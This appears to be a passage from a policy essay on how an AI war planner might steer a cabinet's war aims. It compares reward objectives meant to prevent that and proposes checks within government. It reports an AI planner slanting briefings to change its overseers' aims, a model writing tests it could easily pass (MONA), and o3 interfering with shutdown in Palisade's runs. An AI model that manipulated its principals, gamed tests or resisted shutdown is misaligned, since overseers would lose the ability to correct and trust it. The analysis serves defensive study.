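The remaining objectives refer to how the cabinet's aims would have developed if the planner had done nothing. Natural shifts reward scores each month by the aims the cabinet would probably have held then, weighted by their chances:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \sum_{\theta} P(\theta_t = \theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})\, r_t(\theta)$$

Here π_noop is the do-nothing policy. The objective is meant to avoid lock-in by letting the judge change as people normally do. If the cabinet would have kept its limited aim all year under π_noop, the scores are the same as under initial reward, and the planner stays honest.

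The result changes if the ministers might have widened their aims anyway. If the chance of that is 30 percent, a month of the limited campaign is worth 4.5 points (70 percent of 6 plus 30 percent of 1), and a month of the wider one is worth −0.5. The two campaigns are worth the same when the chance is 55 percent. Above that, the planner scores higher by running the wider campaign even if the ministers still want only the town, and the slanted briefing that comes with it turns a likely change of mind into a certain one.

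Constrained real-time reward uses the same formula as real-time reward but admits only policies that leave the odds of every possible path of aims unchanged:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} r_t(\theta_t)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad P(\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi) = P(\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$$

The slanted briefing breaks the constraint, so the planner gives an honest briefing and scores 72. But an accurate warning that changed ministers' aims would break it too. Unlike the limits discussed earlier, this constraint allows no preference change. In four of the five worked examples where Carroll and colleagues apply it, the system's best policy is to do nothing.

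ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues devised, permits influence on one condition. Every aim that the cabinet could come to hold must rate the planner's policy at least as highly as doing nothing:

$$EU_{\theta}(\pi) \geq EU_{\theta}(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every reachable } \theta$$

EU_θ(π) is the expected total score of policy π when θ is used for scoring throughout. Policies that pass are "unambiguously desirable", the "UD" in the objective's name. The planner must then pick a Pareto-efficient one, meaning that no other passing policy is better by one aim without being worse by another.

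Suppose that without the planner the army would continue the limited campaign. Judged by the limited aim, a year of that campaign scores 72 points, and each month of the wider campaign subtracts 11, so the slanted briefing fails.

ParetoUD allows some useful influence. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a person is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, and every future self they might become agrees that staying stuck is worst. ParetoUD lets an AI system push them towards either career. A planner could likewise help a cabinet that cannot decide whether to relieve a besieged garrison or evacuate it, if both options were better than leaving the soldiers there under every aim the cabinet might hold.

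Under this condition, any reachable aim can rule out advice, however remote that aim is. If a sufficiently slanted briefing could make ministers want total victory, that aim could block a ceasefire that every minister would welcome, even if none of them wants total victory. A condition meant to protect a government from extreme aims would then let the most extreme one limit the advice ministers receive.

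### A cabinet misled by a false report

Most of these objectives look safe in the border war because the cabinet begins with the aim that an honest adviser would leave alone. Suppose instead that the cabinet already wants to topple the enemy government because of a mistaken intelligence report that the enemy is about to invade. The planner discovers the mistake, which nobody else will find. It can say nothing and run the wider campaign, or it can propose the limited campaign with a briefing that corrects the report. The correction would permanently restore the limited aim from the next month.

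The table uses the same monthly scores as before, over twelve months.

| Objective | Original story: honest briefing | Original story: slanted briefing | False report: silence | False report: correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real-time | 72 | 105 | 120 | 67 |
| Final | 72 | 120 | 120 | 72 |
| Initial | 72 | −60 | 120 | 12 |
| Natural shifts | 72 | −60 | 120 | 12 |
| Constrained real-time | 72 | Barred | 120 | Barred |
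| Myopic (first month only) | 6 | −5 | 10 | 1 |
| Privileged, limited aim chosen | 72 | −60 | −60 | 72 |
| Privileged, wider aim chosen | 12 | 120 | 120 | 12 |
| ParetoUD | Allowed | Barred | Allowed | Barred |

Under every objective except privileged reward, the planner leaves the false report uncorrected, and under privileged reward it corrects the report only if the designers chose the limited aim. Initial reward judges plans by the misled cabinet's aim. Natural shifts and constrained real-time reward compare the planner's effects with a world in which the cabinet stays misled. ParetoUD requires plans to be acceptable under the mistaken aim too, which rules out correcting it. These are the same features that stopped the planner from steering an informed cabinet.

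Real-time and final reward fail for a less stable reason, which depends on the scores ministers give. They favour silence because the wider aim earns 10 points a month and the limited one only 6. If ministers who wanted the town gave the limited campaign 12 points a month, correcting the report would earn 133 points under real-time reward and 144 under final reward, against 120 for silence. The planner would then correct the report because corrected ministers give higher marks, but whether the report was true would still not affect the planner's score.

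Carroll and colleagues mention a more direct remedy, scoring each step as the person would if their beliefs were correct. Ministers who knew the truth would want only the town, so this objective would favor the correction over the slanted briefing. It is a privileged reward, with the informed cabinet's preferences as the chosen standard.

It would be the best of these objectives if engineers could build it. They would need a record of which reports were true, and in the middle of a war the planner's own assessment might be the best record available. They would also need to separate what ministers believe from what they want. Carroll and colleagues cite earlier proofs that no method can, in general, learn both a person's preferences and their biases from the person's behavior. Ministers who keep fighting after hearing that the invasion report was false might have disbelieved the correction,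 or might have wanted the enemy government gone all along.

### What doing nothing means in a war

Natural shifts reward, constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD all need a do-nothing baseline. Carroll and colleagues assume one exists but admit it is hard to define in practice. Researchers who study social media have the same problem. To measure how a recommendation algorithm affects its users, they have compared it with a chronological feed, random recommendations, other algorithms and no platform at all.

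The simplest baseline for a war planner is to issue no report that month. But ministers would still have to decide something, and they would probably rely on the last report they had. If the planner told them in March that the offensive was succeeding and then said nothing in April while it collapsed, they would continue the attack. Silence would have affected their aims as much as a briefing would, but a rule that treats silence as neutral would attribute none of that effect to the planner.

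As with the limits on preference change, a more realistic baseline is the human staff that would otherwise have advised the cabinet. The results then depend on how good that staff is. Suppose the staff would have found the false report in month four, and the cabinet would have returned to its limited aim in month five. If the planner finds the mistake in month one, it must wait under constrained real-time reward, because an earlier correction would change the path of the cabinet's aims. It also waits under natural shifts reward, because the first four months are still scored by the wider aim. ParetoUD rules out the early correction as well, because by the wider aim waiting is worth 48 points over the year and correcting at once is worth 12.

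Under all three objectives, the country would therefore fight a wider war for four extra months after the planner had detected that the reason for it was false. On anything that affects the war aim, the objectives limit the planner to the speed of the staff it was meant to improve on. A government might accept the delay if it feared manipulation more, but it should know that the objectives cause it.

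The staff baseline also becomes harder to estimate as the war goes on. After two years, the officers who might have written a rival assessment will have moved on or grown used to the planner's reports. Engineers would then have to guess how the original staff would have assessed a campaign it never saw.

Even with a well-defined baseline, engineers would need a model of how ministers' aims change. Carroll and colleagues sketch a way to learn one from many people in varied states of mind, assuming that people in the same state would score events and change in the same way. That might work for online videos, which have millions of viewers, but there have been few war cabinets, and their deliberations are mostly secret. A model that accurately predicted how each briefing would change ministers' aims would also help someone change them on purpose.

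### Learning an aim without being able to rig it

A planner could also start out uncertain about the aim and learn it from the cabinet while the war goes on. *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* (2020), by Stuart Armstrong, Jan Leike and colleagues, shows that an AI system that learns its goal while pursuing it may steer the learning towards a goal that is easier to score well on. It may also refuse to learn, or choose an option that is worse than another by every goal it might end up with.

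They call a learning process "unriggable" if nothing the system does can change, on average, which reward function it will learn. In simplified notation, for any two policies π and π′:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R_{\text{learned}}] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[R_{\text{learned}}]$$

Suppose the cabinet is equally likely to choose the town or the enemy's capital as its aim, and the planner will adopt whichever aim the cabinet announces. The capital is worth 10 points a month to the planner and the town 6, so the planner gains by slanting its briefing if that would make the cabinet certain to choose the capital. An unriggable process prevents this by keeping the odds even whatever the planner tells the cabinet.

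An objective that keeps the average aim fixed can still reward a planner for cutting the ministers' debate short. Suppose they plan to debate for three months. While the planner does not know the aim, its best choice is the limited campaign, which is worth 3.5 points a month on average. If it persuaded the ministers to settle the matter today by tossing a coin, the odds would still be even, so the average aim would not change. But the planner would know the aim at once and average 8 points a month. It would gain 13.5 points over the three months by replacing the cabinet's judgement with a coin toss.

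Armstrong and colleagues also define a stronger property. A process is "uninfluenceable" if the system learns its reward function only by discovering facts about its environment. The planner can then find out what the aim is but cannot influence it. They prove that every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable.

The mathematics keeps a war planner from influencing the fact that settles the aim, but the designers still have to choose a good one. They could use a sealed statement that the cabinet wrote before anyone switched the planner on. Slanted briefings could not affect that statement, but it produces lock-in, and if the cabinet wrote it while it believed the false report, the planner would learn the mistaken aim. The designers could instead use what the cabinet would have said if the planner had stayed silent, but that brings back the baseline problem.

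### Ignoring gains that pass through ministers' minds

Sebastian Farquhar, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt proposed a different kind of protection in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022). In their method, designers start with a diagram of causes and effects and mark as "delicate" the parts that the system should not use as a means to a higher score. They then train the system only on the effects of its actions that do not pass through those parts.

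In the border war, the cabinet's aim would be delicate. A slanted briefing raises the score by changing that aim, so the training does not count that gain. One way is to calculate the score as if the cabinet had kept the aim it would have had without the planner. The year with the slanted briefing then scores −60, so the planner gives an honest briefing. Carroll and colleagues note that this method is close to their natural shifts reward, so it has the same problem with the false report.

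The method removes a reward for changing ministers' aims but does not stop the aims from changing. A planner trained to save fuel could still win the cabinet over to a blockade as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues call a setting "stable" if such side effects are fairly harmless there. But Carroll and colleagues argue that the earlier paper's own simulated recommender system suggests many real settings are not stable. A wartime cabinet seems unlikely to be stable, since its aims can shift with each month's casualty figures whether or not anyone intends it.

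The method could also remove the reason for having a planner if designers apply it too widely. A warning about an ambush is useful because it changes what ministers believe and therefore what they order. If the designers mark ministers' beliefs as delicate, the planner gets no reward for a useful warning. If they mark only the aims, they must again separate aims from beliefs.

### Making the planner indifferent to a change of aim

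*Corrigibility* (2015), by Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and colleagues, considers an AI system that its operators may want to switch off. If the system's expected score is higher when it keeps running, it has an incentive to prevent this. One remedy the paper examines is utility indifference, an idea from Armstrong's earlier work. The designers add a correction to the score so that its expected value is the same whether or not someone presses the shutdown button.

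New guidance from the cabinet can take the place of the button. When the aim changes, the planner's score changes by

$$C = V_{\text{old}} - V_{\text{new}}$$

where V_old is what the planner could have expected to earn in the remaining months under the old aim, and V_new is what it can expect under the new one.

If the planner slants its first briefing, it can earn 110 points in the other eleven months, compared with 66 under the old aim. The correction subtracts the difference of 44. The slanted year is then worth 61 points and the honest year 72, so the planner no longer has a reason to slant. It also has no reason to resist if the ministers change their minds themselves, because the correction makes up for any points it would lose. Of the ideas here, this one deals best with the choice between following the first month's aim and following the current one.

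The correction term does much less for a misled cabinet. If the planner corrects the false report, the term adds 44 points and the year is worth 111. If the planner says nothing, the year is worth 120. Correcting the report scores 9 points lower because the first month of the limited campaign still loses that much under the old aim. The planner would not resist a correction from someone else, but it gains nothing by making one itself.

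Soares and colleagues found that an indifferent system has no reason to keep its shutdown button working or to build one into other systems it creates, and that it plans as though nobody will ever press the button. A war planner with the same fault would not prepare for a change of aim. It might commit every landing craft to an invasion, leaving none for the smaller operation that ministers would want if they called off the invasion.

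In practice, someone would also have to estimate V_old, which is a forecast of a campaign that will now never happen. If the planner supplied the forecast, it could raise its score by exaggerating how well that campaign would have gone.

### Tests on language models

These proposals assume that engineers can write down the planner's score and adjust it. With a language model, the score shapes the model during training, but nobody can find a term for the cabinet's aim in the finished model. Recent experiments have therefore tested simpler, related ideas.

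The closest work is a 2025 study by Farquhar, Vikrant Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, *MONA* (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval). They trained a language model on multi-step tasks in which an early step could make a later reward easier to earn. In one task, the model wrote tests for a computer program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that its program could easily pass. It stopped doing this under the new method, in which an overseer rated the tests by how useful they looked for the rest of the task, and the training did not pass the reward from the later step back to the earlier one.

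The result is encouraging because writing an easy test and then passing it is much like talking a cabinet into a modest aim and then achieving it. But talking a cabinet into an aim means changing people's minds, which writing a test does not. The overseer in a war would also have to judge a briefing by how useful it looked, without learning from its results. An overseer who believed a false report would probably give a low mark to a briefing that corrected it.

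Tests of whether models accept being switched off are relevant to the problem that indifference is meant to solve. In 2025 Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI capabilities, gave models a series of maths problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they finished. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When the instructions told it to allow the shutdown, it still interfered in 7 runs. Researchers at Google DeepMind argued that the model was trying to finish its task under ambiguous instructions, and reported that the interference stopped once the instructions gave the shutdown clear priority.

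If the findings are right, clear orders may achieve much of what utility indifference was meant to achieve, at least for the models tested. A planner told that new cabinet guidance overrides all earlier guidance might well accept a change of aim without special training. But that instruction would not stop the planner from influencing the guidance before the cabinet issued it.

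## Checks within government on what a planner tells leaders

Whatever objective engineers choose, ministers read the planner's reports before they decide what to order. Officials can add checks at that stage without knowing how the planner was trained. They can change who assesses the war, what leaders put in writing and which plans they see. Governments have tried versions of most of these checks on human advisers. Nobody has published a trial of them on an AI planner that advises on war aims, so the claims below about what each check would catch are inferences from those precedents and from laboratory work.

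### Let someone else keep score

A planner that proposes an offensive and then reports on its progress is assessing its own work. The remedy is a second system, or a human staff, that only assesses results. It receives the raw field reports but not the planner's summaries or recommendation. It uses measures the cabinet chose before the campaign began, and its assessment goes to ministers unedited.

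In the coastal war, this check would expose a planner that reported the share of inhabitants behind the army's lines instead of the share of land because the land figure looked poor. It would also expose a change in the comparison date. It would miss errors in the field reports, because both assessments start from them.

For a second assessment, the government has to pay for another set of data links and another staff with security clearances, and ministers have to decide which account to believe. The second assessment protects a president only if the president learns of the disagreement. In 1967 the national intelligence estimate did not adopt the CIA's rival count of enemy forces in Vietnam.

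### Write down the aim and the stopping conditions first

Before the staff circulates any options, the cabinet writes one page stating its aim, the most lives and time it will give up for that aim, and the events that will make it reconsider. An official outside the planning staff keeps the page.

For the coastal war, the page might list the aim of recovering the whole province, a limit of 25,000 dead, and a review if the war is expected to last more than eighteen months. In the fourth month, the new estimate of two more years would trigger that review. The president might still settle for the port and the road, but would have the original limits to consider.

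Having ministers write down their war aims before they read the planner's advice catches gradual drift in those aims. Ministers who had written "retake the town and go no further" would have to revise that statement before ordering an advance on the enemy's capital. They would also have already formed their own view, as people did in the aircraft experiments.

The page has weaknesses too. Leaders write it when they know least, and in Vego's procedure the staff's estimate comes before the aims, so the staff still influences the page. If the page were binding, the government could not depart from it, so the conditions should force a review but leave its result open.

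Leaders can also loosen a condition once it becomes inconvenient. On 27 September 1950 the American Joint Chiefs of Staff authorised General MacArthur to operate in North Korea, provided no major Soviet or Chinese forces had entered it or threatened to. On 9 October, after China had warned against the advance, they told him to continue even against major Chinese units for as long as he judged he had a reasonable chance of success. This left the decision to stop with a commander who wanted to go on, and Chinese forces drove his army back that winter. If only the cabinet could have changed the condition, ministers would have had to make the decision themselves, though they might not have made a better one.

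### Put a plan for another aim on every menu

This rule requires each menu to include at least one developed plan for a different aim, with its forces, costs and chance of achieving that aim. Someone who favours the plan should sign it. The rule catches a planner that screens out every option that doesn't serve the current aim, as in the menu of three assaults.

Officers have to check the extra plan's supplies and timings, and the government has to keep it secret. The most likely failure is that the plan becomes a token option, like the withdrawal that the Joint Chiefs listed in 1964 and judged by an aim it could not meet. A reviewer could ask whether the army could carry out the plan if the president chose it tomorrow.

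Presidents should be able to waive the rule in writing, since they may have good reasons to exclude an aim, as Obama did in 2009 when he ruled out leaving Afghanistan. The waiver would record who had narrowed the options.

### Give a written reason for each change of aim

When new guidance changes the aim, the leader signs a short note that gives the old aim, the new one, the fact or judgement that led to the change, and its source. If the planner is the only source, another staff checks that fact or judgement before the guidance goes out.

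In the coastal war, the note would name the estimate of two more years. A second staff would examine that estimate and might find the shell shortage that the incomplete report left out. A missing note would also reveal a change that nobody decided on. If the planner's list of smaller goals had grown to include a railway and an airfield, officials would find no note explaining either.

The reason in the note has to be the leader's own. Hill and Blair (2025) warn in *Alien Oracles* that an AI system can give a plausible and comforting explanation that has little to do with how it reached its recommendation. Officials should still keep the planner's drafts and logs for later inspection, and Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, want the Pentagon to preserve readable records of such systems' reasoning. The note takes an hour to write. The larger problem is that leaders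 may write it for historians, leave out the influence of the coming election, or settle the real question in a conversation that nobody records.

### Reword the question and see what moves

A framing-swap test measures how much a planner's recommendation depends on wording. Testers write several versions of the same question with the same facts, run each many times because a language model's answers vary, and count how often the planner makes each recommendation. Here are invented results for the coastal war.

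| Version | Runs that recommend a new offensive |
| --- | --- |
| Asks how to "keep the port" | 12 of 50 |
| Asks how to "avoid losing the hills" | 31 of 50 |
| Asks how to "keep the port" and adds that the president hopes for an offensive | 27 of 50 |

If p_A and p_B are the shares under two versions and n is the number of runs of each, the gap and a rough margin for chance are

$$G = |p_A - p_B| \qquad m \approx 2\sqrt{\frac{p_A(1-p_A) + p_B(1-p_B)}{n}}$$

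The first two versions differ by 38 points, and chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 18. With only ten runs of each, that threshold would be 41 points, so the same gap could be due to chance.

The third version tests for flattery, because the president's hopes are not evidence about the front and should not change the planner's assessment of it. According to Rosen and Anderson-Samways, researchers have observed advanced models telling operators what they want to hear.

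The runs need little besides computing time. The hard part is making sure the versions carry the same information. Three-month and eighteen-month forecasts do not, so ministers need both. The test also cannot detect a constant bias. A planner that recommends the offensive in 45 runs out of 50 under every wording has a gap of zero, and only a comparison with another adviser could reveal the bias.

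Where the result appears also matters. When Smith and colleagues tried an early version of their warning labels on 12 volunteers, people used the short tags beneath each message and largely ignored a side panel that listed everything. If a recommendation changes when the question is reworded, a president is probably more likely to notice this in one line beside the recommendation than in an annex.

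### Rival advisers and rival machines

Someone still has to argue out the disagreements in front of the leader. In "The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy" (1972), the political scientist Alexander George proposed that advisers who really hold different views make their best case to the president, who listens before choosing. Under George's system, the advocates need roughly comparable resources, including information, analytical help and influence. The president also has to take part, and there must be time for debate.

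George also wanted a custodian, such as the national security adviser, to look after the process without pushing a policy. The custodian would help advocates who lack staff and find someone to speak for an unpopular option. George distrusted appointed devil's advocates, who argue against a policy because it is their assigned role and whom colleagues can hear out and then ignore. Lyndon Johnson's circle came to treat George Ball, a State Department official, much like a devil's advocate, although he sincerely opposed escalation in Vietnam.

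AI planners could help with the first condition. A small foreign ministry could use one to assess a settlement in as much detail as a defence ministry assesses an offensive. But a planner used to make the case for a ceasefire is a devil's advocate, so its case carries weight only if a minister or an official adopts it.

Hill and Blair propose getting competing analyses from software, by having several independently developed AI systems work on the same problem. If the systems agree, the recommendation goes to the commander, and if the answers diverge, people investigate. Hill and Blair borrow the idea from field artillery, where crews fire only when separately calculated solutions match.

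The proposal depends on the systems making different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by Elliot Kim and colleagues, compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but the errors of the most accurate models were highly correlated even across companies. The test used exam-style questions, so the figure may not carry over to war plans.

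Suppose two planners each misjudge one assessment in five. If their errors are independent, both are wrong 4 percent of the time, and one in 17 of the answers they agree on is wrong. If the second planner repeats 60 percent of the first's mistakes, both are wrong 12 percent of the time, and one in seven of the answers they agree on is wrong. Ministers might trust an agreed answer more in either case, but it deserves much less trust when the planners tend to make the same mistakes.

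Several AI planners provide only a weak check on one another if they were trained on much the same histories and news and receive the same field reports. Giving them separate sources of information, or assigning each to a department with its own view of the war, would probably help more than adding another brand of model. In exercises, officials could plant errors in the reports and count how often the planners miss the same one.

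### What the rules require in late 2026

The main American policy on military autonomy is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (January 2023). It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that it does not cover decision-support systems, the software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action. They attribute the omission to a flawed presumption that such software preserves human judgement because a person still authorises the use of force. In their view, the software shapes the decision before that person starts to consider it.

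In June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September, to review and update the directive, according to Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. The Department of War's official list, *DoW Issuances*, still showed the 2023 version in mid-August, so that is the latest known text. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that some Democrats in Congress fear the update will weaken safety rules.

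The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April to move towards more automation and did not announce the change, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The new text anticipates systems in which AI starts an action and people monitor it. It calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not supply them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

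Congress may also add rules. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defence bill that would require human supervision, records of the data and logic behind target selection, and a store of reports on failures and near misses. The draft would forbid AI to decide to launch a nuclear weapon, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The committee wrote these provisions for autonomous weapons and military AI, and most of them apply more easily to a missile than to a forecast about a ceasefire. The bill's future remained uncertain in mid-November, after the midterm elections, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

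Last year's defence law comes closer to planning software, because it provides for a team to develop a standard way to assess the department's AI models. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want to go further by bringing decision support into the directive. They would make a named person accountable for each engagement in which AI recommends targets or lethal force, and require legal review of the software. Their proposals mainly concern strikes, so even if the Pentagon adopted them all, a planner's advice could still persuade a president to widen a war without breaking a rule.

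### The Australian proposals

A project at the Australian National University dealt directly with advice to political leaders. In *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, Erskine collects recommendations from more than twenty researchers who studied AI in decisions to go to war. Australia's Department of Defence funded the work with a grant and officials commented on the drafts, but the researchers are responsible for the proposals.

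Several proposals would help governments check what an AI planner tells leaders. Yee-Kuang Heng recommends that Australia's net assessment, which compares the strength of rival states, include a "challenge function" to question intelligence that AI helped to produce. Jenny Davis wants senior officers and intelligence specialists among the core decision makers, because technicians who understand only the software cannot judge the advice. Mitja Sienknecht proposes an oversight body of experts in law, ethics, technology and civil society, placed within the military but with strong links to politics. Zena Assaad and Elizabeth Williams suggest an independent regulator, like those for other high-hazard technologies such as nuclear power. Ashley Deeks would use contracts to give the defence department a clear view of a system's data, training and limits. That information would also help officials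 judge whether two planners are independent of each other.

Erskine worries that decision-support systems will make judgements about whether a war is permissible seem more certain than they should. Offering leaders options that serve more than one aim would partly address this. The project studied how wars begin, so applying its advice to changes of aim during a war goes beyond what it studied. Its recommendations also rest on argument, and nobody has tested whether a challenge office would catch a slanted planner.

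### The case against

The first objection to these checks is that they take time, and an enemy will not wait for them to finish. Osonde Osoba, one of the project's researchers, describes a hypothetical state whose slow AI governance delays its decisions enough to weaken deterrence. Hill and Blair cite a 2024 simulation of a Taiwan crisis in which leaders slowed down as they questioned an AI system's logic.

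The objection that checks take too long is strong for missile defence but much weaker for war aims. The 2009 Afghanistan review lasted about three months, and a framing test can run overnight. Governments can also do much of the work in advance, by keeping the second assessment running and a plan for another aim up to date. Some decisions must still be made quickly, such as whether to widen a war after an attack. An emergency exemption could let leaders act first and complete the checks within thirty days, but by then the army may have crossed a border. Officials could also come to use the exemption routinely. Erskine and Davis warn that states may shorten the time for checking until people regard the checks as redundant.

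The staffs involved in these checks have their own interests. A planning staff that controls the data can withhold it from the rival assessor, and an office that lost an argument over strategy can reopen it by complaining about the planner's framing. Whoever picks the rival assessor can choose one likely to reach the conclusion they want. In 1976 the CIA let a panel of outside experts, known as Team B, challenge its estimates of Soviet power. The members were known hawks, their report was more alarming than the CIA's, and much of it later proved exaggerated.

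Leaders may prefer the agreeable answer, which is harder to remedy because the checks are meant to serve them. Before the invasion of Iraq, Douglas Feith's office at the Pentagon produced its own account of links between Iraq and al-Qaeda. Feith defended it as healthy criticism of the CIA, while Senator Carl Levin called it intelligence manipulated to support the policy. With AI planners, a president could get similar support in an afternoon by rewording the question until one produced the desired answer. Somebody outside the president's office could detect this if they had access to a log of every question.

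Checks can also create false confidence. Paul Lushenko, another of the project's researchers, surveyed officers at two American war colleges and found that human and regulatory oversight affected how much they trusted military AI. A planner that always slanted its advice the same way would pass the framing test, and ministers who knew it had passed might question it less. When officials report that a planner has passed, they should therefore also say what the test cannot detect.
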